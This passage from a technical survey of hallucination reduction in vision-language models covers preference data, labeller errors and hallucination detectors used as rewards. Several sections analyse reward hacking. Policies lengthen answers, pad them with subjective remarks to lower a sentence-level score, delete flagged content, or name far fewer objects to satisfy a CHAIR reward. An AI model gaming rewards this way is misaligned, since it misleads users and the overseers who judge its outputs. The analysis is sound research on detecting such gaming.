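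Training reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's responses that contained an invented object from 46.3% to 5.3% on Object HalBench, and from 36.4% to 13.4% on AMBER. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs reached 6.7% and 15.5%, so the pairs account for most of the improvement. The grading may not explain the rest, because introducing $S$ also changes the overall size of the penalty. A run with a constant weight of the same average size would separate the two effects.

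When Xiao, Huang and colleagues had LLaVA rewrite responses without the detector's list of errors, the figures were 42.1% and 32.4%. LLaVA evidently couldn't find most of the errors by itself.

### Can a policy learn from another model's wording?

In 2025 the debate moved from the error marks to the corrected text. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argued that corrections by people or a stronger model are often so unlikely under the policy that DPO can hardly teach the policy to produce them. They call a response on-policy if the reference policy assigns it a probability above some small threshold, and off-policy otherwise.

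The argument starts from the KL penalty in the objective that DPO solves. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty for raising a response's probability to one in ten is 6.7 reward points if it starts at $10^{-30}$ and 0.46 if it starts at one in a thousand.

The gradient of the DPO loss creates a second obstacle. Each pair has a weight in training, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the gap between the two log-ratios grows. Suppose training raises the probability of the preferred response from $10^{-30}$ to $10^{-10}$ and leaves that of the rejected one unchanged. The weight then drops to 0.01, so the pair has almost no further influence on the model, even though the model will still practically never write the preferred response.

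Yang and colleagues conclude that a strictly off-policy response can "never" be learned, but that is true only if its probability is exactly zero, which a language model doesn't assign. In practice, the obstacle is a large penalty. The probability of a whole response is also a poor measure of how off-policy it is, because any long description is extremely unlikely, even one the policy generated. The average log-probability per token is more informative. Yang and colleagues measured it on 200 heavily revised responses and found that ordinary DPO barely changed it.

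Their remedy, OPA-DPO, makes the corrected responses likely under the policy before DPO begins. GPT-4V corrects the policy's responses with as few changes as possible. The policy then undergoes ordinary supervised training on the corrected responses and a set of reference answers. The resulting model is both the starting point and the reference model for DPO, which also includes terms adapted from MDPO. The table shows the share of responses with hallucinations after training on 4,800 examples.

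| Model and benchmark | DPO without the supervised step | DPO with it |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, AMBER | 22.6% | 11.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Object HalBench | 23.0% | 13.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, AMBER | 27.5% | 12.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, Object HalBench | 32.7% | 16.3% |

Supervised training alone gave the smaller model 23.2% on AMBER, so neither stage alone comes close to the combined result. These comparisons don't prove that the probability of the corrections explains the difference, because the combined method also trains the model for longer and lets it move much further from its starting point.

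Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, keeping the rejected responses and replacing only the preferred ones. The replacements were either the policy's own error-free responses or the dataset's reference answers. After training on the policy's own responses, 13.7% of the model's responses on Object HalBench contained an invented object, compared with 24.3% after training on the reference answers. The reference answers should have been at least as accurate, so the difference probably comes from their wording, length or choice of content.

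*P$^2$-DPO* (2026) repeats this objection against preference data from external sources in general. Off-policy text can still be useful, though. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization*, Fu, Xie and colleagues (2024) mostly used captions by GPT-4V as preferred responses. To get rejected responses, they provoked errors in the policy by removing the visual tokens with the most attention, making the model continue a description past its natural end, or putting false information in the prompt. Training on about 22,000 pairs took LLaVA-1.5-7B from 35.1% to 15.8% on AMBER. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) similarly has the model insert errors to create its own rejected responses.

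### Labelling the policy's own responses, again and again

Both responses in a pair can also come from the policy. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *RLAIF-V*, before Yang and colleagues made their argument. The policy answers the same prompt several times with different random seeds. As in FaithScore, one model splits each answer into single claims and another checks them. In *RLAIF-V*, the second model, the labeller, does this by answering yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a tennis ball between the dog's paws?" A response's score is minus the number of claims for which the labeller gives "no" a higher probability than "yes", and the response with the higher score is preferred. The researchers also filter the pairs so that preferred and rejected responses have nearly the same average length, since a short answer has fewer chances to be wrong.

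After a round of DPO, the policy makes different errors, which the old pairs don't represent. RLAIF-V therefore generates new responses with the updated policy, labels them and trains again, for four rounds of 4,000 instructions each. With LLaVA-NeXT 34B as the labeller, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses with an invented object on Object HalBench fell from 54.5% to 10.5%, below the labeller's own 12.6%. In human evaluation, the share with any kind of error fell from 67.1% to 44.5%.

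Yu, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether human corrections worked better. They used the instructions from the RLHF-V data. After training on the policy's own responses, 10.1% of descriptions contained an invented object, compared with 25.7% when the human-corrected responses were the preferred ones, even though the corrected text was more accurate. The corrected responses originally came from models other than LLaVA-1.5-7B, so this result also fits the on-policy argument.

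Yang and colleagues point out a drawback of using only the policy's responses. If every sample mentions the tennis ball, no comparison penalises it. And because RLAIF-V compares error counts, a description with two false claims can be preferred to one with three.

Yu, Xu and colleagues try to remove such cases. They trained a classifier to detect whether a response contains any hallucination, and dropped every prompt whose sampled responses were all bad or all good. Without this filter, they had nearly twice as much data but worse results. The hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions, was 65% without the filter, 34% with it, and 61% for the untrained model. Training on pairs in which both responses may be wrong cancelled the benefit on that benchmark, though results on Object HalBench still clearly improved. The filter can't help with prompts that the policy always gets wrong,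 because it discards them.

Other recent work keeps the policy's own text but compares single sentences. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called SENTINEL, in which the policy writes several candidates for the next sentence of a description that is correct so far. Object detectors check whether the objects each candidate mentions are in the image. A candidate with an invented object becomes the rejected sentence, and one without any becomes the preferred sentence. SENTINEL then adds the preferred sentence to the description and repeats the procedure.

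The two responses in such a pair begin with the same text, which cancels in the loss, so training takes the location of the error into account without any special weights. Peng and colleagues also found that removing invented objects from the second sentence of a description led to fewer in later sentences, which is a reason to correct errors early. They report that hallucination fell by about 92% on Object HalBench and 65% on AMBER.

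The data contain only about 8,600 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B, according to *Context Blindness in DPO* (2026), which reuses them. *HII-DPO* (2026) adopts the same sentence-by-sentence format because a rejected full response may contain much true information. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a topic-level variant that groups parts of sentences by topic and replaces them one topic at a time.

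### Are finer labels better?

Many of these papers credit fine-grained feedback for their results, but few of their comparisons isolate its effect. Yu, Yao and colleagues found that 200 of their corrected responses reduced hallucinations about as much as a dataset of rankings roughly ten times the size, but the two datasets also differ in their responses and annotators. When Xiao, Huang and colleagues replaced their sentence-level feedback with coarse feedback from GPT-4V, the AMBER figure rose from 13.4% to 27.3%, but the labeller had changed too.

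A fair test trains on the same pairs with and without the finer weights. Three of the papers include one.

| Source | What the loss adds | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, Yao and colleagues | Weight of 5 on corrected tokens | Human check, 146 responses | 57.5% | 55.5% |
| Xiao, Huang and colleagues | Severity weight on the rejected response | AMBER | 15.5% | 13.4% |
| Yang and colleagues, 7B | Sentence weights for severity and type of error | AMBER | 12.6% | 11.6% |
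| Yang and colleagues, 13B | The same | AMBER | 14.6% | 12.8% |

All four differences favour the weights, but all are small. The first is three responses out of 146, and in that experiment there were fewer errors about position but more about number. On AMBER, a difference of one or two points is about as large as the expected sampling error between two independent runs. The severity weight in the second row applies to a whole response, so that row tests grading but not location.

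Changing the source of the preferred text shifted the results by 10 to 16 points in the experiments above. On this evidence, the source of the pairs matters far more than how precisely the loss targets the errors within them. This may be partly because shared words cancel out, so the loss on lightly edited pairs is already concentrated on the error.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of using the same labeller: checking each claim in a response separately, and giving the whole response a single score. People agreed with 96.7% of the preference pairs produced by claim checks and 66.7% of those produced by whole-response scores. After training on the claim-check pairs, 20.6% of the model's responses contained an invented object. With whole-response scores the figure was 53.1%, barely below the untrained model's 54.5%. DPO received only one label per response in both cases, and checking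 claims separately helped because it made that label more accurate.

### When the labeller hallucinates

If the labeller rejects a true statement, training makes that statement less likely, and the policy learns to leave out things it identified correctly. If the labeller misses a hallucination, it can end up in the preferred response, and DPO may make it more likely.

The first kind of error can be very common. Xiao, Huang and colleagues tested labellers on segments that people had checked. GPT-4V, with two examples in its prompt, caught 98.7% of the hallucinations, but only 59.7% of the segments it flagged were hallucinated. Together with its overall accuracy of 63.3%, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged nearly four in five of the accurate segments. By the same calculation, their trained detector wrongly flagged about one in seven. The detector may have outperformed GPT-4V because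 it learned partly from GPT-4's judgements of descriptions, which GPT-4 made using human annotations of the objects in each image.

Human labels have gaps too. Gunjal and colleagues let annotators leave some words unmarked and counted those words as accurate. Most were connecting words and stock openings, but any error an annotator overlooked would also have been counted as accurate.

More accurate labellers tend to produce better models. In the RLAIF-V experiments, using a smaller labeller reduced agreement with human judgements from 96.7% to 90.0%, and the share of responses with an invented object rose from 20.6% to 33.0%. However, higher agreement doesn't guarantee a better model. VL-Feedback, a dataset in which GPT-4V ranked responses from existing models, reached 92.3% agreement, but the model trained on it invented objects in 37.9% of responses. Agreement is also a lenient measure,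 since it counts a pair as correct when people consider the two responses equally good.

The model that labels responses doesn't have to be better than the model being trained. Training OmniLMM-12B on its own labels of its responses reduced its hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 19.4% to 4.5%. Answering a yes-or-no question about one claim is easier than writing a correct description, so a model can catch some of its own errors. It presumably misses false claims that it would also confirm when asked about them. After training, people still found hallucinations in 35.6% of its responses, down from 52.7%.

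Developers have tried to limit labeller errors by giving the labeller more information or by discarding doubtful cases. Yu, Xu and colleagues give their classifier the correct answer along with the response. Peng and colleagues use two object detectors and ignore any object on which the detectors disagree. This removes errors that only one detector makes, but not errors that both make.

Models also can't learn a distinction from labels that rarely contain it. Xiao, Huang and colleagues found little improvement in errors about actions and relations, and suggest that their preference data contained few such errors. In *FINER*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026) later tested several of the trained models on questions in which one detail may be false. A model scored only if it chose the right answer from five options for both the true and the false version of a question. Random guessing would succeed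 4% of the time. On questions about relations between several objects, the RLHF-V model scored 1.6%, the 13B OPA-DPO model 2.2% and the 12B RLAIF-V model 19.2%. InternVL-3.5-14B, a newer model, scored 47.0%. The other three models are older and have different bases, so their scores don't measure the training methods alone.

Xiao, Kim and colleagues then trained InternVL-3.5-14B with DPO on pairs of short answers about such details, and its score on the relation questions rose to 71.2%. A text-only model had generated the false details from existing captions, and most of the answers followed templates. The preferred answers were therefore not samples from the policy, though an answer that begins with "Yes" or "No" is probably closer to the policy's own output than a rewritten paragraph is.

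## Hallucination detectors as rewards

For preference data, labellers judge a batch of responses before a round of training begins. In reinforcement learning, a detector scores new responses throughout training, so the kinds of false statement it misses matter more. If the policy writes one of these, training may reward it for writing more.

### A reward model that missed hallucinations

Sun and colleagues ran into this problem in 2023, in early experiments for their model LLaVA-RLHF, when the reward model sometimes failed to detect the policy's hallucinations. They attributed these failures to the fact that the reward model began as a copy of the same fine-tuned vision-language model as the policy and inherited that model's poor match between image and text.

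The usual remedy is to collect fresh human comparisons of the policy's latest responses. This is expensive, and Sun and colleagues doubted that more comparisons would make the reward model much better at judging images, so they gave it written facts instead. For COCO photographs, its input includes five human captions along with the image, the prompt and the response, both when it is trained on comparisons and when it scores the policy. If none of the captions for the photograph of the dog mentions a ball, the reward model can use that to give "with a tennis ball" a lower score, even if it can't tell from the image whether there is a ball.

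They also added two rules. Where the right answer is known, a response that gives it earns 2 extra points. The second rule adjusts the score for length, because trained models had become wordier and their longer answers contained more hallucinations. The adjustment is

$$k \times \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{896}$$

with $k = -40$ for detailed descriptions, $-10$ for general questions and $+2.5$ for complex reasoning. A 200-token description therefore loses 8.9 points, while a reasoning answer of the same length gains 0.6.

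The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter policy. GPT-4 grades the answers on both benchmarks. LLaVA-Bench measures general quality, and MMHal-Bench focuses on hallucination, with scores from 0 to 6.

| Training | Reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | None | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7B | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 13B | 93.4 | 1.8 |
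| With captions and both rules | 13B | 94.1 | 2.1 |

A larger reward model improved general quality but not the hallucination score. Adding the captions and rules raised that score to 2.1, but because both were added at once, the comparison can't separate the effect of the captions from that of the length penalty.

The average score rose even though the share of responses with a hallucination went from 67% before reinforcement learning to 68% after it, and from 55% to 57% for a 13B policy. GPT-4 gives 0 to 2 points to a response with a hallucination and 3 to 6 to one without, depending on how informative it is, so the average must have risen because GPT-4 found the responses more informative.

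Sun and colleagues attribute the failure of ordinary reinforcement learning on MMHal-Bench to reward hacking, with the policy writing longer responses to get higher scores from the reward model. They present this as an observation, without a curve comparing reward with human judgement or a count of the hallucinations the reward model missed. The unchanged score of 1.8 would fit the looser definition of reward hacking, in which quality stalls while the reward rises.

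### What captions leave out

Captions introduce their own errors because their writers don't mention everything in a picture. If none of the five captions mentions the cushion, they give the reward model no more support for it than for the tennis ball, even though a description that includes the cushion is correct. The model also receives the image and learns from the judgements of people who looked at it, so it could learn to accept such details. Sun and colleagues did not measure how often it does.

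Another of their results is consistent with this problem. "Yes" is the right answer to half of the questions in POPE, the test of whether objects are present. The 7B model answered "yes" to 47.1% of them before reinforcement learning and 41.8% after it, and its overall score fell slightly. Penalising true but uncaptioned objects could make a model more reluctant to confirm that objects are present, though the drop could have other causes.

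Their evaluation also relied on written descriptions. The version of GPT-4 that graded MMHal-Bench could not process images, so it received a list of objects and a human answer, with a warning that the answer might be incomplete. Its verdicts agreed with human ones in 94% of the cases they checked. Labels made for detectors can also mark factually correct elaboration as hallucination. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) gives examples from a dataset called SHEEP.

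### Scoring sentences and clauses

Gunjal and colleagues used their M-HalDetect annotations to train a reward model that scores parts of a response. They replaced the output layer of InstructBLIP with a classifier and trained it to predict a label at the last token of each sentence or segment. A sentence counted as inaccurate if any part of it was inaccurate or unclear. The classifier labeled 79.2% of sentences and 83.9% of segments correctly, but the segment version required the end of each segment to be marked in advance, so it could not score new text.

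The sentence-level reward model was tested by having it choose among descriptions, without reinforcement learning. InstructBLIP wrote 64 descriptions of a photograph, and the reward model picked the one with the lowest average of $-\log p$ over its sentences, where $p$ is the predicted probability that a sentence contains no hallucination. A description whose two sentences have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.40. People judged 87% of the descriptive text in the selected descriptions accurate, slightly more than the 83% for the paper's fine-grained DPO. The share was 71% for InstructBLIP's ordinary output and 53% for the worst-scoring of the 64 descriptions. Using the same reward model to choose among 16 descriptions from mPLUG-Owl, a different vision-language model, raised the accurate share from 48% to 71%.

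Selection optimizes against a reward model much less strongly than reinforcement learning can. The KL divergence between the best of 64 samples and ordinary sampling is at most $\log 64 - 63/64$, or about 3.2, and selection can't produce a response that the model would practically never write. These good results therefore don't show what would happen over hundreds of training steps.

Even so, Gunjal and colleagues found a weakness that a policy could exploit. The version of the classifier with only two labels, accurate and inaccurate, gave subjective remarks a very high probability of being accurate. A description's score is the average negative log of these probabilities across its sentences, so lower is better, and subjective remarks can hide a doubtful sentence. One descriptive sentence with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69. Adding three remarks about the cosy atmosphere, each with a probability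 of 0.99, lowers the score to 0.18, although the description is no more accurate. They therefore selected descriptions using a version with a separate label for subjective analysis. They also noticed that some descriptions had become slightly more generic, which they took as a hint of overfitting to the training objective.

Jing and Du (2024), in *FGAIF*, did use reinforcement learning, with AI labels in place of human ones. ChatGPT extracts single facts from each clause of a response and sorts them into facts about objects, attributes and relations. LLaVA 1.5 then checks each fact against the image. From these labels, three reward models learn to detect the three kinds of error. At the last token of clause $i$, the policy receives

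$$r = -\left(w_o r_o^i + w_a r_a^i + w_r r_r^i\right)$$

where the three $r^i$ are the outputs of the object, attribute and relation models and the $w$ are weights. All other tokens receive zero. For "with a tennis ball between its paws", the penalty arrives at "paws". PPO, with the settings that Sun and colleagues used, credits each token with the sum of the rewards from that point on, minus a prediction of that sum. The penalty therefore also affects the accurate words before the false clause, but not the words after it.

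| Rewards used | Responses with a hallucination, MMHal-Bench | Descriptions with an invented object, CHAIR |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 67% | 7.0% |
| One reward model with a single score | 60% | 7.0% |
| Three models, without objects | 56% | 6.8% |
| Three models, without attributes | 45% | 6.3% |
| Three models, without relations | 44% | 6.4% |
| All three models | 36% | 6.2% |

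On MMHal-Bench, the difference between a single score and three scores per clause is about 23 of the 96 responses. That is much larger than the one or two points that finer weights added in DPO. The difference on CHAIR is small. The comparison changes both the number of reward models and the size of the unit they score, so finer units may not account for the whole gain.

The labels come from a model closely related to the policy. The self-labelling results from RLAIF-V suggest that such a model can still catch many errors when it checks claims one at a time, but a misreading that both models share would go unpenalized.

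Jing and Du's measurements also raise doubts about the earlier length penalty. In their tests, the 13B version of LLaVA-RLHF wrote descriptions about seven times as long as the 7B version's and more than three times as long as the original LLaVA-13B's.

### A score for every token

A detector that judges each token needs training data with a label on each token, which people would take a long time to produce. Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TLDR*, instead created errors by having a text-only language model change one detail in a correct caption or answer, such as a colour, a number or the side on which something stands. If "a dog is lying on a sofa" becomes "a cat is lying on a sofa", then "cat" gets a bad label and the other words keep good ones. They then trained a vision-language model with a small extra layer to predict these labels.

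The detector labelled 98.6% of tokens correctly, but more than 95% of the tokens are good, so a detector that never flagged anything would score above 95%. Average precision on bad tokens is more informative. It is calculated from a ranking of tokens from most to least suspicious, and is 100 if every bad token comes before every good one. The detector scored 41.3, a larger version scored 45.7, and GPT-4o, given only instructions, scored 19.7. Errors about spatial relations were the hardest to detect.

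Detectors for text have a similar difficulty with rare errors. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained small models to flag mistakes in mathematical solutions, giving extra weight to the rare bad tokens. Their smallest detector improved from 9.9 to 63.6 on a score that combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right. But it also wrongly flagged more tokens in correct solutions to the same set of problems, 5.2% instead of 1.1%. If each flag lowered the reward, an error-free answer of 200 tokens would be penalized about ten times.

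False alarms matter less when someone checks the flags. With tokens marked by TLDR, human annotators corrected captions in 33 seconds on average instead of 111. TLDR also flagged 25 of 800 captions written by GPT-4V. When GPT-4V revised them with the tokens marked, people judged 12 revisions better and two worse. Without the marks, they judged two better and two worse.

Fu, Xiao and colleagues present their detector, TLDR, as suited to reinforcement learning, but they left training a policy on its scores to later work. They found that training the detector could also improve the model it was built on. When they restored PaliGemma's original output layer and applied a quarter of the weight changes, the share of hallucinated tokens in its captions fell from 4.4% to 0.17%, although this was measured with TLDR itself. On an independent set of counting questions, accuracy rose only from 69.2%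 to 71.7%, and with the full weight changes it fell to 12.5%.

A detector trained on artificial errors, made by slightly editing correct captions, may also be less accurate on the errors a policy makes, particularly after training has changed those errors.

### Perceval: penalties inside GRPO

Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with such a detector in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*. Their detector, Perceval, is a process reward model, which evaluates the steps of a response as well as the final answer. It outputs its verdict as text, unlike TLDR, which assigns a number to each token.

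The questions in the training data came mostly from visual search, where a model has to find small objects in large images. Qwen2.5-VL answered the questions and made realistic mistakes along the way. A stronger model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checked each answer step by step. Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were fine-tuned to reproduce these checks.

Perceval compares the claims in a response with the image, then either labels the response correct or lists the false passages, copied word for word. For the first of the four answers about the cup, the list should contain "with a tennis ball". A program searches the response for each listed string and marks the matching tokens. If Perceval changed a word while copying, an exact search would find nothing and the error would not be penalized.

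The marks change the advantage that GRPO assigns to each token:

$$A'_{i,t} = A_i - \alpha \, m_{i,t} \, |A_i|$$

Here $A_i$ is the ordinary advantage of response $i$, $m_{i,t}$ is 1 for a flagged token and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the penalty's strength. The table shows the result for $\alpha = 0.5$, which makes the effect easy to follow, and for 0.1, the value Min, Zhou and colleagues chose.

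| Token | Ordinary advantage | With α = 0.5 | With α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged, in a right answer | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Flagged, in a right answer | +1 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| Unflagged, in a wrong answer | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Flagged, in a wrong answer | −1 | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| Flagged, when all answers score alike | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the second row shows, a false phrase in a right answer never gets a negative advantage. Training still makes "with a tennis ball" more likely there, only by less than it would otherwise. Whether the phrase becomes more or less common overall depends on where it appears. If a share $q$ of its appearances is in right answers with an advantage of +1 and the rest in wrong answers with −1, its average advantage is

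$$q(1-\alpha) - (1-q)(1+\alpha) = 2q - 1 - \alpha$$

This is positive when more than 55% of the ball's appearances are in correct answers for $\alpha = 0.1$, or more than 75% for $\alpha = 0.5$. So training can still make the invented ball more common if it tends to appear in correct answers about the cup.

The last row follows from multiplying the penalty by $|A_i|$. When all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, the flags have no effect on the policy, however many false phrases the answers contain. The detector therefore can't reduce false phrases in the reasoning on questions that the policy always answers correctly. It also doesn't restore credit to true statements in wrong answers, such as the statement that the dog is lying on a sofa.

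Min, Zhou and colleagues used Perceval only on the perception questions in the training data and ordinary GRPO on the other questions, such as mathematics problems. The results are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | 3B, GRPO | 3B, with Perceval | 7B, GRPO | 7B, with Perceval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* (visual search) | 80.1 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| BLINK (basic perception) | 49.1 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
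| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 62.1 | 64.9 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| MathVision (mathematics with figures) | 23.4 | 26.3 | 28.0 | 30.9 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 83.3 | 86.5 | 85.2 | 84.4 |

Each model improved on seven of the eight benchmarks, including three not shown. The gains are mostly modest. V* has only 191 questions, so its differences amount to six questions for the smaller model and four for the larger. Still, improvement on so many benchmarks is unlikely to be pure chance, and mathematics improved even without penalties on mathematical training data. However, all eight benchmarks grade the final answer, not whether the policy wrote fewer false statements before reaching it.

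The choice of $\alpha$ made a large difference. On V*, the 3B model scored 80.1% with no penalty, 83.3% with $\alpha$ at 0.1 and 78.5% with $\alpha$ at 0.3. The strongest penalty was also worse than none on RealWorldQA and MathVision. Min, Zhou and colleagues suspect that it penalizes harmless words, such as articles and prepositions, inside the flagged passages. A larger $\alpha$ would also amplify any false alarms. The reported gains may be slightly too high because they come from benchmarks that were also used to compare the settings. For the chosen setting, the ChartQA score is 85.0% in this comparison but 86.5% in the main results.

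Perceval can also help without further training. When it flags a passage, the policy discards that passage and everything after it, then generates a new continuation. With up to 16 attempts, this raised the 3B model's accuracy on V* to 89.5%, compared with 85.9% for taking the most common of 16 answers.

### Would a fixed detector hold up under longer training?

Min, Zhou and colleagues tested for reward hacking by plotting the share of responses that Perceval flagged during training. The share fell and then levelled off. They took the plateau as evidence of real improvement, because they thought a continued fall would have suggested that the policy was learning to evade the detector.

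The plot can't establish this, because the measurements come from the detector whose reliability is in question. A policy that made fewer errors would also produce a falling curve, and a plateau is compatible with Perceval missing more and more errors. Suppose a policy makes 100 errors and the detector catches 80. Training removes 60 of those 80 and none of the other 20. Flags fall by 75% but errors by only 60%, and the detector now catches just half of the 40 that remain. If training also raised the number of missed errors from 20 to 90, the policy would make 110 errors, more than at the start, and the curve of flags would look the same.

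They also argue that lowering the advantage of some tokens gives the policy a less direct target than a single score for the response. That is plausible, especially with $\alpha$ at 0.1, since the policy gains little by avoiding a small penalty. But a small penalty also limits how much the policy can learn from the detector's correct flags.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing*, give their detector a larger role. Their policy answers questions about aerial and satellite images. A detector looks for hallucinations in the first answer, and if it finds any, the policy receives its explanation and writes a revision. The reward is

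$$R = 0.4R_{\text{acc}} + 0.2R_{\text{hallu}} + 0.2R_{\Delta} + 0.1R_{\text{fmt}} + 0.1R_{\text{safe}}$$

The terms stand for a correct answer, the detector's assessment of the final text, the improvement in that assessment since the first answer, the right format, and not changing a correct answer to a wrong one. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by up to 11.6 points.

The same detector thus supplies the advice and 40% of the maximum reward, and a policy could score well on it by deleting whatever it flagged. The improvement term creates another odd incentive. Suppose one response is free of hallucinations from the start, and another has a bad first draft and a perfect revision. The two are equal on every other term, but only the second gets credit for improvement, so the first gets a lower reward as the formula stands. Training compares the two directly if they belong to the same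 group.

A better test would keep the detector fixed, continue training well after the detector's scores level off, and have people check the responses at intervals, including those it passed. No one appears to have published such a test for a hallucination detector in a vision-language model. In July 2026, Yao and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier systematic study of how reward hacking emerges in multimodal reinforcement learning.

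Work on text-only models shows the risk of using a fixed reward. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept exploiting this until training collapsed. The paper proposes a reward model that also reads the policy's internal states and adapts as they change.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) made nearly the opposite choice in *Features as Rewards*. They rewarded a text-only model using probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. During training, the probes use activations from a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the policy's text, so the policy can't earn a higher reward just by changing its own activations. It could still learn wording that the probes misclassify. The complete system was 58% less likely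 to hallucinate than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the policy making fewer false claims unprompted, and the rest came from flagging and correcting claims while the model wrote.

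## Fewer errors by saying less

A hallucination detector penalises only what a response states. A policy can therefore lower its penalty by stating less, even if the detector never makes a mistake.

Suppose an image contains 12 objects. One description names 10 objects, 2 of which are not in the image, so its error share is 20% and its coverage is 8/12, or 67%. Another names 3 objects, all in the image, so its error share is 0% and its coverage is 25%. A reward of $1 - \text{CHAIR}_i$ gives the first description 0.8 and the second 1.

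This reward also keeps the second description short. Adding an object raises the expected reward only if the chance that the object is present exceeds the share of mentions so far that are correct. When every mention so far is correct, adding another object cannot raise the reward, and adding a doubtful one lowers the expected reward.

The share of responses with at least one invented object is even easier to lower by mentioning fewer objects. If each mention has an 8% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, 34% of descriptions with five mentions contain an invented object. Cutting the mentions to three lowers this to 22%, although the model is no better at judging what is in the image.

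### What preference training does to coverage

*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) compares LLaVA-1.5-7B with four preference-trained versions of it. All four made fewer errors, but their coverage fell from 80.5% to between 65.1% and 76.2%. Their captions stayed long, so a word count would not have revealed the loss.

Part of the improvement was real. With coverage restored to within one point of the original model's, the RLAIF-V model still had an error rate 5.2 points lower. The remaining advantage was only 1.9 points for CHAIR-DPO and 1.1 points for CSR.

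Older results on AMBER are more mixed. The first four rows below come from the MDPO paper by Wang and colleagues. The last three come from Fu and colleagues, whose own method is in the final row.

| Model and method | Responses with an invented object | Coverage | Real objects lost per invented object removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, RLHF-V | 36.4% → 25.1% | 51.0% → 46.1% | unclear |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, HSA-DPO | 36.4% → 13.4% | 51.0% → 47.3% | 1.1 |
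| Bunny-3B, MDPO | 64.9% → 37.7% | 75.6% → 67.4% | 1.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MDPO | 34.7% → 24.5% | 51.8% → 52.4% | none lost |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, CSR | 35.1% → 16.9% | 51.8% → 45.0% | 2.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, CLIP-DPO | 35.1% → 16.6% | 51.8% → 47.8% | 1.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Fu and colleagues | 35.1% → 15.8% | 51.8% → 50.2% | 0.6 |

The last column is calculated from coverage and the per-object CHAIR scores, and is approximate because AMBER averages its scores over images. For every 100 objects in the images, Bunny named about 75.6 real objects and 8.2 invented ones before training, and about 67.4 real objects and 3.5 invented ones afterwards. That is 8.2 fewer real objects and 4.7 fewer invented ones, a ratio of 1.7.

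The two 13B rows need some caution. The MDPO paper lists identical AMBER figures for the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5, which casts doubt on the baseline. It also lists RLHF-V at 12.2% on Object HalBench, the same as the published result for Muffin, so that row probably describes a model with a different starting point.

Even so, a model can make fewer errors without losing much coverage. Among the 7B models in the table, the method with the fewest hallucinated responses lost only 1.6 points of coverage. Fu and colleagues mostly used detailed GPT-4V captions as preferred responses, which may have helped, since a model can't imitate those by saying little.

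The same method can also affect two models differently. MDPO lowered Bunny's coverage by 8.2 points but did not lower LLaVA's. Before training, Bunny named far more objects than LLaVA and made far more errors, so it may have had more doubtful mentions to drop. After training, it still covered more than LLaVA did.

### When caution is a fair trade

In the example with 12 objects, switching from ten mentions to three removes two invented objects and five real ones, or 2.5 real objects for each invented one. The switch is worthwhile if an invented object does more than 2.5 times as much harm as an omission. Someone who can't see the image and has to act on the description might accept this loss, while someone who wants to search a photo collection might not.

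Lost coverage is reward hacking if it does more harm than the avoided errors would have done. We can check this without agreeing on exactly how to weigh omissions against errors, by looking for another policy that makes about as few errors and omits much less.

Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) make such a comparison in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*. They trained InstructBLIP with PPO on COCO photographs, first with $1 - \text{CHAIR}_i$ as the reward and then with a score that also counts coverage. They kept the model frozen and trained only a prompt prefix of 20 learned vectors.

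| Reward | Mentions that are correct | Coverage | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 71.3% | 60.9% |
| CHAIR only | 93.7% | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| CHAIR and coverage | 93.2% | 70.2% | 17.8% |

For every 100 objects in the images, the CHAIR-only policy names about 50 fewer real objects than the policy in the last row, while avoiding fewer than 4 additional invented ones. It therefore omits about 13 more real objects for each additional invented one it avoids. Few uses of a description would justify that tradeoff, so this is a clear case of reward hacking.

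### Paying for coverage

The score in the last row is an F1 score, which combines the share of correct mentions with coverage:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct mentions}}{\text{all mentions} + \text{objects in the image}}$$

The longer description in the example scores 16/22, or 0.73, and the shorter one 6/15, or 0.40, so the order is now reversed.

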